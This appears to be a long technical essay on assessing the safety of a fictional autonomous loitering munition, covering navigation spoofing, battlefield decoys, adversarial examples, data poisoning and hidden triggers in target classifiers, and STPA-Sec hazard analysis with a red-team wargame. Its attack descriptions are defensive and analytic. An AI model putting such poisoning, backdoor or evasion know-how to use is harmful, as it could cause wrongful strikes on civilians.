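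These results are for civilian receivers and may not apply to protected military ones. In December 2011, Iran captured a CIA surveillance drone, and an Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed its communications and then spoofed its GPS. Shepard and colleagues call the claims "highly questionable" because the drone should have been using encrypted signals. They add that some experts thought spoofing might have worked if the drone switched to civilian signals when it lost the military ones. An assessor should therefore check whether a weapon has a protected signal and what it does if it loses that signal.

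Skill was a larger obstacle to spoofing in 2012 than it is now. Humphreys told the US Congress that year that the average person couldn't build a spoofer like his team's, although new tools were bringing the technology within reach of ordinary criminals (*Taking It to the House*, 2012). His team estimated that more than 100 university researchers worldwide could build one with a year's work. States have since deployed many spoofers. In May 2026, Lithuania counted 36 Russian spoofing transmitters in Kaliningrad, up from three at the start of 2025, with effects reaching 450 kilometres (*How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO*, Defense News, 2026).

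### Stray drones over the Baltic

Several Ukrainian long-range drones have exploded or crashed in countries they were not supposed to attack. On 25 March 2026, while Ukraine was striking the Russian port of Ust-Luga, one drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 kilometres away. Nobody was hurt. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) quotes Estonia's military commander, who was fairly confident that the drone carried explosives. Another drone detonated in Latvia the same night.

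The interference is well established. A team from Gdynia Maritime University and the University of Colorado traced a year of it to two coastal sites in Kaliningrad, Defense News reports. It is less clear whether Russia steers the drones into NATO countries on purpose. A Ukrainian foreign ministry spokesman told the Kyiv Independent, in *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026), that Moscow does so deliberately, and the foreign minister has said that Ukrainian investigations proved it. ERR's summary describes a plausible mechanism, in which false signals place a drone much deeper inside Russia than it really is and the drone turns west to correct its course. But the same thing would happen if Russia were only trying to protect its ports, and Ukraine has an interest in blaming Russia for damage that Ukrainian weapons did.

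Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, was more cautious in December. According to his figures in ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026), 39 Ukrainian drones entered Estonian airspace during the year, out of thousands sent against nearby Russian targets, and six crashed or came down in Estonia. He listed mistakes in the drones' settings, technical faults and Russian air defence as possible causes. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states on 11 November. One flew over Lithuania and Latvia before reaching Estonia, and Herem said nobody could give a substantiated explanation of why.

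The figure of 39 doesn't measure how often interference succeeds. It leaves out every drone that missed its target inside Russia, and Herem acknowledged that Estonia's radars detect low-flying objects only intermittently. It also includes any drone that strayed because of an ordinary fault. No one has shown that these were failures of target recognition. The incidents do establish that armed drones can end up in the wrong country during a war with widespread navigation interference, and that investigators may be unable to work out the cause even when they have the wreckage.

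Ukraine has a system called Lima that jams and spoofs satellite navigation, apparently with some success, according to RNTF's *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They're in Peru* (2026), which cites a New York Times report. Russia has equipped some of its Geran attack drones to navigate by comparing the ground with stored images, a Ukrainian defence adviser says in Murdoch (2026), *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*. Jamming satellite signals is less effective against these drones, but their cameras depend on seeing the ground. *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground* (Stanovych, 2026) reports an adviser's warning that Ukraine may have to consider turning off road lighting if the drones attack in large numbers at night. Such a blackout would camouflage the landscape without requiring a transmitter.

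### Decoys in Ukraine

Decoys are common on both sides, in the air and on the ground. Russia launches the Gerbera, a drone that resembles the Shahed attack drone on radar but weighs about a tenth as much. Lrytas puts its price at about $10,000, against $50,000 for a Shahed, and cites an estimate that perhaps half the drones Russia launches are such decoys. A smaller Russian drone, the Parodiya, carries a reflector that makes it look larger on radar, much as the Quail did. Some Gerberas carry small warheads, so a defender who identifies one still can't assume it is harmless.

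Ukrainian volunteers build plywood copies of the M777 howitzer that soldiers can assemble in minutes. Suciu writes in *Война муляжей и мистификаций*, a Russian translation of his National Interest article, that one purpose of Ukrainian decoys is to use up Russian loitering munitions such as the Lancet. He also cites a BBC report that more than half of some types of weapon deployed in Ukraine are imitations.

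If that figure is right, decoys could draw a large share of the attacks by a weapon that can't recognise them. Suppose 12 plywood replicas stand among ten real howitzers, and the weapon attacks whichever it finds first. On average, 55 per cent of its attacks will hit replicas, even if it never mistakes a rock or a lorry for a howitzer. Each of those attacks wastes munitions and endangers anyone near the replica. It is arguably also an unintended engagement under the US definition, since the commander meant to attack real howitzers.

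The evidence that decoys work is weaker than the evidence that they exist. Gauss advertises that its inflatables can deceive radar and that customers have tested them in combat, but it has a commercial interest in these claims. Several outlets have repeated the Telegraph's figure of roughly $120 million for Russian imports from China. TechRadar's *Russia is turning to Chinese-made inflatable tanks, jets and fake airfields* points out that the customs category behind this figure also covers camping and sporting goods, so it can't show what Russia spent on decoys. Even a reliable count of decoys wouldn't show how many drew fire. Reports of strikes on decoys mostly come from the side that placed them, and the side that fired has a strong incentive to claim it hit a real target.

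Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the Telegraph that decoys have become more important because large equipment is difficult to hide now that drones watch the battlefield. Decoys also take up the enemy's time before anyone fires, because analysts have to verify each target, but an autonomous weapon that searches on its own has no analysts to check its targets.

### A correct classification in the wrong place

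A false position can cause the fictional loitering munition to attack the wrong vehicle even if its classifier makes no error. Suppose its commander has authorised attacks along a road between kilometre 0 and kilometre 5, measured eastwards. Friendly armoured vehicles are parked at kilometre 7.5, outside the area. An opponent spoofs the munition's navigation receiver so that it reports a position three kilometres west of the true one. The munition then places the friendly vehicles at kilometre 4.5, inside the authorised area.

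The autopilot corrects for this, as the Texas drone's did, and flies three kilometres too far east. The munition therefore patrols from kilometre 3 to kilometre 8 while reporting that it is inside the authorised area. At kilometre 6.5, it reports its position as kilometre 3.5. Its camera and radar detect a friendly armoured vehicle one kilometre ahead, and the classifier correctly labels it "armoured vehicle" with a share of 0.95. The software adds one kilometre to the false position and places the vehicle at kilometre 4.5. The share exceeds the threshold, the coordinates lie inside the boundary and the authorised time is still running, so the munition attacks.

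The arithmetic also explains why the munition doesn't miss. Let w be its true position, d the measured distance to the vehicle and e the navigation error. The vehicle's true position is w + d, but the report gives

w + e + d

The boundary test uses this false position. To steer, however, the munition only needs the difference between the vehicle's reported position and its own:

(w + e + d) − (w + e) = d

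The error cancels out, and the munition hits the vehicle precisely. With the same error, a drone that flies to fixed coordinates would strike the ground three kilometres from its target, where there may be nothing to hit.

Afterwards, the munition's log would show that it had identified an armoured vehicle with high confidence and attacked it inside the authorised area and within the time limit. An investigator who had only the log would conclude that the munition had carried out a lawful order. The recorded time might also be false. If the munition takes its clock from the same receiver, an opponent could make it treat the authorised period as still running after it had ended. The White Sands researchers controlled the timing of a civilian receiver from a distance.

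Software that compared a sudden jump of three kilometres with the munition's speed would flag it, and a protected receiver might reject the false signal altogether. But any steady error that carries the wrong vehicles across the reported boundary is enough, so the opponent doesn't need the precise control that the Texas team found so difficult. The error might even come from a transmitter that someone had set up only to protect a port.

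## Deceiving the classifier

An opponent can deceive the weapon's classifier without interfering with its sensors or navigation. The usual method is an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered so that a trained model gives a wrong output. An adversarial pattern can change the label a classifier gives a tank even when the tank is in plain view, because the pattern exploits what the model learned from its training images. A camouflage net works by hiding information, so it also deceives a person looking at the same picture.

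### The definition

Let f be the trained model, x the original input and y the correct label. The altered input x + δ is an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with δ in S

In the fictional munition, x is the grid of numbers inside the box the software draws around a vehicle. A second grid of the same size, δ (delta), holds the change to each number. S is the set of changes the attacker can make, and f(x + δ) is the label the model gives the altered picture.

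A change to the picture deceives the classifier only if the correct label stays the same. Replacing a tank with a lorry also changes the picture and the output, but the new output is right.

An attacker who wants a particular wrong label, t, has to meet the stricter condition f(x + δ) = t. For example, someone who wants the munition to attack an ambulance needs the classifier to label it "armoured vehicle" with a score above the decision threshold. A tank crew trying to avoid attack has more options, since "lorry", "ambulance" or no detection would all serve their purpose.

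### Why trained models are vulnerable

A classifier uses thousands of numbers at once, and tiny changes to them can add up. Suppose the munition has a clear view of an ambulance and calculates raw scores of 1 for armoured vehicle, 2 for lorry and 4 for ambulance. The shares are then 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. Suppose the box contains 10,000 pixels, and a slight change to each one raises the armoured-vehicle score by 0.0005. Together the changes raise that score from 1 to 6 and its share from 0.04 to 0.87. The munition would now classify the ambulance as a target at a threshold of 0.6, but not at 0.9.

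Real networks do more than add, but they often behave much like a sum when the changes are small. The same arithmetic explains why ordinary noise rarely deceives a classifier. If the change to each pixel were as likely to lower the score as to raise it, the changes would mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by only about 0.05. Tests with noisy pictures therefore provide little evidence of how a classifier will handle deliberate alterations.

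Models also learn whatever happened to separate the classes in their training images, even if it isn't part of the vehicle. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) examines classifiers for synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed image by combining echoes that a moving antenna collects. Maps of how much each part of the image influenced the output showed that the background had more influence than the target. A classifier like this can do well in tests with familiar backgrounds and still change its answer when someone alters the ground around the vehicle.

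### Why a small δ is the wrong measure

Many researchers define S by size, allowing each pixel to change by at most a small amount, ε. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) reports tests of such alterations on small robot cars that steered by camera. It assumes an attacker who has already broken into the car's software and knows the model completely. The altered pictures pushed the cars off course, but so did overwriting the steering commands, which took almost no computing. An intruder with that much access to a munition wouldn't need to alter pictures either. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) raises the same objection to threat models that begin with a break-in.

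An opponent beside the road can repaint an entire vehicle but can't edit pixels. The limit ε is mainly meant to keep changes too small for people to notice, and there may be nobody watching the munition's video. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes patterns that cover a whole vehicle to hide it from detectors, and calls this research highly relevant to military applications. A proof that no change of up to 3 per cent per pixel can alter a label doesn't cover fresh paint, which can change a pixel by most of its range.

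Physical opponents have limits of their own, which ε doesn't describe. Their pattern has to survive printing, sunlight and dust, and it has to work from wherever the weapon happens to be. Let C(s, v) be the picture the camera takes of a scene s under viewing conditions v, such as distance, angle and light. If a(s) is the scene after the opponent has altered it, a more useful measure is the share of conditions v for which

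f(C(a(s), v)) ≠ y

The opponent chooses the alteration a, but the weapon's flight path and the weather largely determine v. A success rate means little unless the researchers also state the range of v.

### Attacks before and after launch

Attacks on a classifier differ in when the attacker acts and what access that requires.

| Attack | When the attacker acts | Access required | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
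| Evasion | During the search | The vehicle or its surroundings | A tank gets the label "lorry" |
| Induced false recognition | During the search | The vehicle or its surroundings | An ambulance gets the label "armoured vehicle" |
| Data poisoning | Before or during training | Training images or their labels | The finished model overlooks one type of tank |
| Hidden trigger | During development, then again during the search | Training data or the model, then the scene | The model works normally until a certain marking comes into view |

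Researchers often call both attacks that take place during the search "evasion", but the table separates them because one protects a target and the other creates one. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025), a review of 237 papers, also groups attacks by whether they affect the data, the training or the model in use.

An attacker may be able to poison training data without breaking into the developer's systems, because developers need pictures of enemy vehicles and the enemy has some control over which pictures exist. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* warns that a military that poisons an opponent's data to fool a targeting system may unintentionally cause civilian harm. False labels that teach the munition's model to treat some tanks as lorries could make it worse at telling the two apart, so that it also labels some lorries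 as tanks.

A hidden trigger is particularly hard to find by testing, because the trials will almost certainly not include the secret marking. A model with a hidden trigger could therefore do very well in 10,000 test encounters, and the score would correctly measure its performance without the trigger. Besides testing, developers have to protect the training data and model files and record where both came from.

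### Transfer to an unknown model

Attackers can deceive a classifier most effectively if they have a copy of it. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways an attacker could get one. The developers may have used a published model, or the attacker may obtain the software and reverse-engineer it. Attackers might recover a copy from a munition that lands without exploding, which would expose every other munition that uses the same model.

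An attacker without a copy of the classifier has to rely on transfer, in which an alteration developed on one model also deceives another. Transfer can work because models trained on similar images tend to learn similar features.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured transfer using simulated aerial pictures of vehicles with patterned decals on top. They developed the patterns with full knowledge of two models, then tested them on others. The patterns succeeded in about 15 per cent of cases against one of the known models, a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects. Against five other segmentation models not used in development, average success rates ranged from 2 to 78 per cent.

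Keeping the model secret would therefore have protected some of these systems, but not the one with the 78 per cent rate. That model may be an outlier, since Shrestha and colleagues flag an anomaly in the share of its pictures that counted as attackable. Even so, the result shows that secrecy is not a dependable defence.

In the same experiments, a pattern developed specifically against a model called Swin-T at first succeeded in only 0.5 per cent of cases, about as often as a plain decal. An error in the researchers' own procedure caused the low rate, which could have been mistaken for immunity. After they corrected the error, the rate rose to 5.9 per cent. An assessor who is told that an attack failed should therefore ask how competent the attempt was.

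### Distance, angle and a single pattern for every view

The success of these patterns depended heavily on the view. For one of the patterns tested against the known segmentation model, Shrestha and colleagues report the following rates in simulation:

| Viewing condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Near-overhead, from 19–30 metres up | 69% |
| Near-overhead, from 50–63 metres up | 4% |
| Within 10° of straight down, all heights | 29% |
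| More than 60° from straight down, all heights | 0% |

Lighting mattered less, with rates between 11 and 17 per cent from morning to evening. Height matters because each pixel covers more ground from higher up, which averages out the pattern's detail. A camera with a longer lens could presumably pick up the same detail from further away.

If a munition searches from several hundred metres, such a pattern might have no effect until the final dive. That is too late to save the tank if the munition classifies it only once, at search height. Checking the label again during the dive is a sensible precaution against hitting the wrong vehicle, but the pattern could then make the munition abandon a correct attack.

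An attack is also less likely to succeed when one pattern must work on many vehicles from many positions. Shrestha and colleagues fitted a separate pattern to each of 24 pictures, and all 24 attacks succeeded. When they used a single printable pattern for every vehicle and view, it succeeded on ten of the same pictures. A picture of a vehicle vanishing from a model's output may therefore show only what is possible for that picture.

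The researchers then printed a decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them. In the 21 pairs of pictures that matched the simulated heights, the decal never succeeded. If p is the true success rate and the attempts are independent, the probability of no success in 21 attempts is

(1 − p)²¹

The chance of seeing no success falls to 5 per cent when p is 13.3 per cent, so the test can't rule out lower rates. At the 12.1 per cent the simulation predicted, the chance was still about 7 per cent. The 21 pairs also came from only seven poses, so they give less evidence than 21 independent attempts would. Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying the result to full-size vehicles outdoors.

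### Tests on real vehicles

Du and colleagues tested printed patterns on real cars in 2021. They filmed a street from about 40 metres up in a building, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They had full knowledge of the detector and had made the patterns using pictures of the same two places. With a pattern in place, the detector's average confidence that a car was present fell to between 20 and 75 per cent of its value without one. In sunlight, a roof pattern cut confidence for the same white car to 29 per cent of normal in the street, but only to 75 per cent in the car park.

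Whether a car is detected depends on the software's confidence cut-off, so these figures are not success rates. In one picture the confidence dropped from 0.91 to 0.29, which would hide the car from software with a cut-off of 0.5 but not from software with a cut-off of 0.2.

Hartnett and colleagues got the opposite result a year later. They had a drone film a Jeep in the Californian desert, mostly from about 120 metres up, with patterns on the vehicle and on the ground. They tried four versions of a detector and found no frame in which a pattern worked as intended. The patterns had worked when they inserted them digitally into pictures, and worked moderately well in close-up phone photographs. In a digital check, resizing a pattern or its background by about a tenth removed the effect.

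The two results are compatible. Hartnett and colleagues filmed from at least twice as far away, in dust and glare. They had prepared their patterns with pictures of other places, and most of the patterns weren't designed to tolerate changes of scale. The experiments suggest that an attacker who knows both the model and the place can lower a detector's confidence at moderate distances, but that the effect can vanish without those advantages. Hartnett and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples don't pose a serious threat to overhead detection with current models and methods. That conclusion seems too strong for a test with one vehicle at one site, and they acknowledge that their investigation wasn't comprehensive.

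More recent papers add less independent field evidence than their number suggests. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) presents outdoor figures that Du and colleagues had already published in 2021, but Shrestha and colleagues cite it as independent evidence that patterns work less well outdoors than on a computer. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that a printed roof pattern cut an undefended detector's confidence to 0.01, while a detector trained to resist such attacks kept a confidence of 0.75. However, the paper's side-street setting comes from earlier work, apparently that of Du and colleagues, so this may not be a separate field test either.

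### Radar and infrared

Most of the radar results come from simulations. In *SAIPAS* (2025), simulated reflectors near a vehicle deceived one radar classifier in 69.1 per cent of cases. The attacker had complete knowledge of the model, and the simulation covered a continuous range of viewing directions. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, criticise earlier attacks on radar detectors for neglecting physical limits. They propose an attack closer to real jamming, but say only that it has strong potential for physical use.

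These classifiers work on detailed radar images. The fictional munition's radar is much simpler, so the 69.1 per cent figure can't serve as an estimate for it.

A thermal camera also needs separate tests, because a printed pattern that deceives an ordinary camera may be invisible to it, like the ambulance's red cross. Success against an infrared pedestrian detector shows that models using thermal images can also be deceived, but it doesn't establish how often an attack would work for vehicles seen from the air.

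### From a wrong label to a wrong action

Nguyen and colleagues cite an automated driving experiment in which attacks caused misdetection more than 70 per cent of the time but had no effect on the complete system, which included tracking, planning and control.

The munition's tracking stage could provide similar protection. Suppose a pattern causes an ambulance to be labelled "armoured vehicle" in 30 per cent of frames, and the munition requires that label in at least six frames out of ten. If errors in different frames are independent, the pattern succeeds in about 5 per cent of encounters. But successive frames are nearly identical, so their errors probably aren't independent. If the pattern works in every frame from one side of the road and in none from the other, and 30 per cent of approaches come from the side where it works, it still succeeds in 30 per cent of encounters. Developers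 therefore have to count errors by encounter, because both cases have the same error rate per frame.

### Optimised patterns and ordinary disguise

Hartnett and colleagues argue that adversarial attacks are of most interest if they work better than cheap, existing methods of hiding vehicles or creating false ones. They didn't make that comparison, but several studies compared optimised patterns with random ones of the same size. The table gives detection accuracy (0 to 100) for digitally inserted patterns. Each row uses a different dataset, so results should only be compared within a row.

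| Test | No pattern | Random pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woo and Lee, pattern on car roofs | 56 | 20 | 6 |
| Hartnett and colleagues, cars filmed from aircraft | 45 | 27 | 0 |
| Hartnett and colleagues, military vehicle filmed from a drone | 71 | 71 | 2 |

In Woo and Lee's test, a random pattern produced about 70 per cent of the loss of accuracy. In the test with the military vehicle, a random pattern had no effect, so the entire effect came from optimisation. Shrestha and colleagues found that between half and nine tenths of their success against box-drawing detectors came from simply having a decal present. Du and colleagues compared optimised and random patterns only on a computer. Outdoors, they compared cars carrying optimised patterns with bare cars, so the effect of a random pattern there is unknown.

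A random pattern is also a weak substitute for real disguise. A net or tarpaulin can cover the whole vehicle, works against people as well as software, and requires no knowledge of the model. Retraining the classifier doesn't make it useless. For a parked tank, a net or tarpaulin is probably the better choice in most cases.

An optimised pattern needn't obstruct a vehicle that has to move or fire, and it can produce errors that no ordinary disguise would cause. In an essay for IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks gives the example of a classifier that labels a turtle as a rifle, a mistake no intelligence officer would make. He accepts that such attacks take considerable effort, but argues that military systems will operate where the other side has the time and ability to prepare an attack, often on ground it controls.

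A safety assessor has to consider both disguise and optimised patterns, because a defence against one may do nothing against the other. Software that looks for suspicious patterns won't find a tank under a net, and a classifier trained on pictures of netted tanks may still fail on an optimised pattern. If disguise is easier, that is a good reason to rate evasion as highly feasible, but the assessment should still include optimised patterns, especially for errors that endanger civilians.

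### Hiding a tank and endangering an ambulance

A pattern that hides a tank from the fictional munition makes the mission fail, but one that makes an ambulance resemble a tank may lead the munition to kill the people inside.

Most of the aerial and radar experiments tested ways to hide objects from detection. Shrestha and colleagues, Du and colleagues, and Woo and Lee all tried to hide vehicles, while *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) tried to hide aircraft. *SAIPAS* also concerns evasion. Hartnett and colleagues tested for false detections as well, and their patterns produced many in digital tests but none in the aerial footage. Outside aerial imagery, the turtle is one example of making a classifier recognize something that isn't there, and Nguyen and colleagues made robot cars follow lane markings projected onto the floor.

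The success rate for hiding an object can't be used as the rate for causing false recognition. Hiding is usually easier, because false recognition requires the classifier to give one particular label a high enough score for long enough to pass the tracking stage. It also has to work at the distance where the munition makes its decision, and fine patterns are weakest at long distances. However, an ambulance that already looks somewhat like an armoured vehicle to a thermal camera may need only a small change to be misclassified as one.

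A pattern that makes ambulances look like targets also matters at a much lower success rate than one that hides tanks. A pattern that hid tanks 4 per cent of the time would be nearly useless to their crews. If a pattern made the classifier identify ambulances as targets 4 per cent of the time, the error rate would be about 17 times the 0.24 per cent that the munition's developer measured in trials without an enemy. A developer who has tested only patterns that hide targets can't rule out such a rate, however good the results were.

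Hiding a tank from the classifier can lead a munition to kill the people in an unaltered ambulance. Suppose the munition attacks the vehicle with the highest share for "armoured vehicle", if that share exceeds 0.6. A tank with a share of 0.95 is parked near an ambulance with a share of 0.67, so the munition attacks the tank. If the crew's pattern lowers the tank's share to 0.5, only the ambulance exceeds the threshold, and the munition attacks it instead.

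## Analysing hazards and attacks together

In the last example, a tank crew disguised its tank and so caused the deaths of people in an ambulance. A list of component faults wouldn't include this case, because no component failed, and a list of attacks on the classifier would probably include only the tank's escape. An analyst is more likely to find the case by starting from the deaths and working back through everything that could make the munition cause them.

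System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working back in this way. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain it in a handbook for engineers. An extension called STPA-Sec adds deliberate attacks by an enemy, so one analysis can cover these as well as accidental causes such as dust.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Older methods of hazard analysis mostly identify which components can fail and what each failure would cause. Leveson and Thomas argue that this misses accidents in which every component meets its specification. In one of their examples, a Navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software had a function, apparently unknown to everyone involved, that substituted another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead.

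STPA therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, and then for the reasons a person or program might give them. The method has four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify the unsafe control actions, and find their causes.

### Losses and hazards

A loss is anything the people responsible for a system regard as unacceptable. For the fictional munition, the list might be:

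- L1: Civilians, medical staff or friendly soldiers die or suffer injury.
- L2: The mission fails because enemy armoured vehicles escape.
- L3: The enemy obtains the munition's software.

The analysts then list the hazards that could lead to each loss:

- H1: The armed munition is heading for something its commander has not authorised it to attack (L1).
- H2: The munition is unable to attack an authorised vehicle within its reach (L2).
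- H3: An unexploded munition with readable software is lying where the enemy can collect it (L3).

Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components in a hazard, because that narrows the search too early. By this rule, a classifier error is a possible cause of H1. The hazard in the first example, an armed munition with a false report about an ambulance, is a narrower version of H1. H1's broader wording also covers a correct report about a vehicle in the wrong place, and an attack that continues after a recall.

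The handbook also warns against words such as "unsafe" and "unintended", which don't specify the dangerous condition. Engineers therefore have to translate "unintended engagement", a term from the Pentagon's directive, into a condition they can check, such as H1, before adding it to their list of hazards.

Negating a hazard gives a safety constraint. For H1, the constraint is that the munition must not head for anything outside its authorisation. A second constraint is that, if it does so anyway, the error must be detected and the munition diverted before impact.

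### The control structure

The second step is a diagram of who or what gives commands, and what information each controller receives in return. Suppose an operator can recall the fictional munition by radio. The diagram then contains these controllers:

| Controller | Commands | Information it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Sets the target class, area and time limit | Intelligence and the operator's reports |
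| Operator | Launches or recalls the munition | Radio messages from the munition |
| Engagement rule | Starts or breaks off an attack | The perception pipeline's report |
| Flight control | Steers the munition | Motion sensors, navigation and the engagement rule's command |

In this diagram, the perception pipeline is a source of feedback, not a controller. Its output updates the controller's internal picture of the situation, which STPA calls the process model. The engagement rule's process model consists of a share for "armoured vehicle", a pair of coordinates and a time.

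An arrow in the diagram shows only that a command or message can pass along it, not that the command will be obeyed or that the message is true. Even so, the diagram can reveal gaps before the detailed analysis starts. Here, the operator can send the munition a recall command but may receive no image of the vehicle it is about to hit.

### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard when given or withheld in a particular context. Analysts check each command for four kinds of error. The table shows this check for the engagement rule's command to attack.

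| Kind of error | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The rule doesn't command an attack when an authorised armoured vehicle is in view | H2 |
| Given | The rule commands an attack when the vehicle in view is an ambulance | H1 |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The rule commands an attack after the authorised time has ended | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The rule continues an attack after the vehicle has left the authorised area | H1 |

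Each entry describes the real situation. "The rule commands an attack when the classifier has mislabelled an ambulance" would be a poor entry because it includes one explanation and could divert attention from others, such as two tracks swapping histories.

The analysts keep an entry on the list even when a safeguard exists. The operator's recall might save the ambulance, but the munition still shouldn't attack it, and the recall may fail when it is needed. STPA considers the worst case, which suits the analysis of attacks because an opponent will try to cause that case.

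### Accidental and deliberate causes

In the final step, analysts look for the causes of each unsafe control action. The controller may have failed, its rule may be wrong, another controller may have sent it a bad command, or its information about the situation may be wrong. A correct command can also have no effect. For example, the engagement rule might trigger an abort command when the munition is already too close to turn away.

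Leveson and Thomas add security at this stage by asking how an adversary could bring about the same cause. For feedback, this means asking how someone could insert, imitate, alter, intercept or read it. The next table applies this question to an attack on an ambulance.

| What goes wrong | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors receive a misleading view | Smoke hides half of the ambulance | Someone covers half of it |
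| The model has learned the wrong distinction | The training images lacked this type of ambulance | Someone has poisoned the training images |
| The position is wrong | The receiver is faulty | Someone spoofs the navigation signal |
| The recall doesn't arrive | A hill blocks the radio link | Someone jams it |

Much security work begins with a catalogue of threats. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, focus instead on the system structure that lets threats cause a loss. This helps with the munition because its developer can't choose the enemy's methods but can change how the engagement rule handles a doubtful report.

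### From a false classification to a design requirement

Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake in this step is to list single factors, such as "smoke", instead of scenarios that show how several factors combine. A full scenario for the fictional munition might run as follows:

1. A sheet covers the rear half of an ambulance inside the authorised area.
2. The classifier, which can't answer "none of these", gives "armoured vehicle" a share of 0.67.
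3. The threshold is 0.6 and the tests of place and time succeed, so the engagement rule commands an attack. This is the unsafe control action.
4. The armed munition is now heading for an ambulance, which is hazard H1.
5. The operator has no picture of the vehicle and doesn't recall the munition. The people in the ambulance die, which is loss L1, and the attack is an unintended engagement.

A developer who looked only at the second stage would probably try to improve the classifier. The whole scenario suggests that the engagement rule must not command an attack unless enough of the vehicle is visible to distinguish it from every protected class. Trials would have to determine how much must be visible.

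The requirement also shows that the original design lacks feedback the engagement rule needs. The pipeline reports a share but not how much of the vehicle that share is based on, so the rule can't apply the new test. The developer has to add this measurement to the pipeline's output. The same change protects both an ambulance behind smoke and one that an enemy has covered.

The analysts must next examine the new requirement. An enemy could protect a tank by covering half of it, which is hazard H2 and would hinder the mission. If someone fixes a plywood turret to a lorry, the whole vehicle is visible, so the requirement has no effect and another is needed.

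*A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2017) gives a short example that shows why the causes matter as much as the constraint. The loss is the death of friendly soldiers in a strike by an armed drone, and the hazard is their presence in the target area. The constraint forbids a command to fire while they are there. But if the sensors wrongly show the area as clear, perhaps because of a cyber attack, an operator would break the constraint while trying to follow it. Before building the constraint into the drone, an engineer must decide what evidence counts as "clear" and what should happen when that evidence is missing.

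### Four relations between requirements

Safety and security requirements on the same list can affect one another. *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (Torkildson, Li and Johnsen, 2019) distinguishes four relations between them, taken from earlier work by Piètre-Cambacédès. The examples here come from the fictional munition.

*Independence* means that neither requirement affects the other. For example, the explosive must withstand heat in storage, and the developer must encrypt its archive of training images. Engineers can handle these requirements separately.

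*Mutual reinforcement* means that meeting one requirement helps to meet another. For example, if the munition measures the authorised time with its own clock instead of the satellite-navigation receiver, neither a receiver fault nor a spoofed signal can extend the attack period.

*Conditional dependence* means that one requirement holds only if another does. Suppose trials have shown that the classifier meets its safety requirement. Those results apply to a munition in the field only if the munition carries the same model, so the safety case depends on preventing anyone from replacing or altering the model file.

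*Conflict* means that meeting one requirement works against meeting the other. For safety, any friendly unit that sees the munition diving towards an ambulance should be able to stop it. For security, the munition must reject a stop command that it can't authenticate, because the enemy would otherwise use such commands to protect its tanks. A friendly unit without the right key then can't save the ambulance. Karanikas (2018) mentions the locked cockpit door on aircraft, which keeps out hijackers but can also keep out someone trying to help.

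Menon and Vidalis's *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* proposes resolving conflicts through defence in depth, the layered protection that both disciplines already use. The munition could combine an authenticated recall with a short time limit that needs no radio. This would reduce the harm from a missing key but wouldn't protect an ambulance that the munition finds in the first minute.

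*From antagonisms to synergies*, a systematic review, found that researchers concentrate on conflicts between safety and security and rarely analyse how the two reinforce each other. They also study the effect of security on safety much more often than the reverse. The shortage of published examples of reinforcement is therefore poor evidence that it is rare.

### Defenders and attackers with the same method

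*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes an exercise at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. A Blue team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and select defences, while a Red team used a modified form to design attacks. Earlier research at the institute had found two weaknesses in red teaming of generative AI, which means testing a system by taking the attacker's side. Testers had focused on the AI model instead of the whole system, and had not connected their attacks to real harm. The researchers wanted the exercise to correct both weaknesses.

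The system was a swarm of surveillance drones guarding the perimeter of a military base. A single operator stated what the swarm should do, and an AI agent turned this into mission commands. A flight-control system flew the drones, and a computer-vision model reported what their sensors detected.

Both teams worked through the four steps, but with different aims and information. Blue listed the losses and hazards to prevent, drew the actual control structure, identified unsafe control actions and looked for attacks that might cause them. It prioritised defences that would work in several scenarios. Red chose the losses it wanted to cause. It had incomplete knowledge of the system, so it prioritised attacks that would work on many possible designs and noted what reconnaissance it would need.

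Without the diagram, Red worked out five responsibilities that any such system would have: planning the mission, avoiding obstacles, turning the plan into actions, keeping the drone stable and on its route, and recognising and remembering information worth reporting. All five existed in Blue's system, so keeping the design secret would have given Blue little protection against this stage of Red's analysis.

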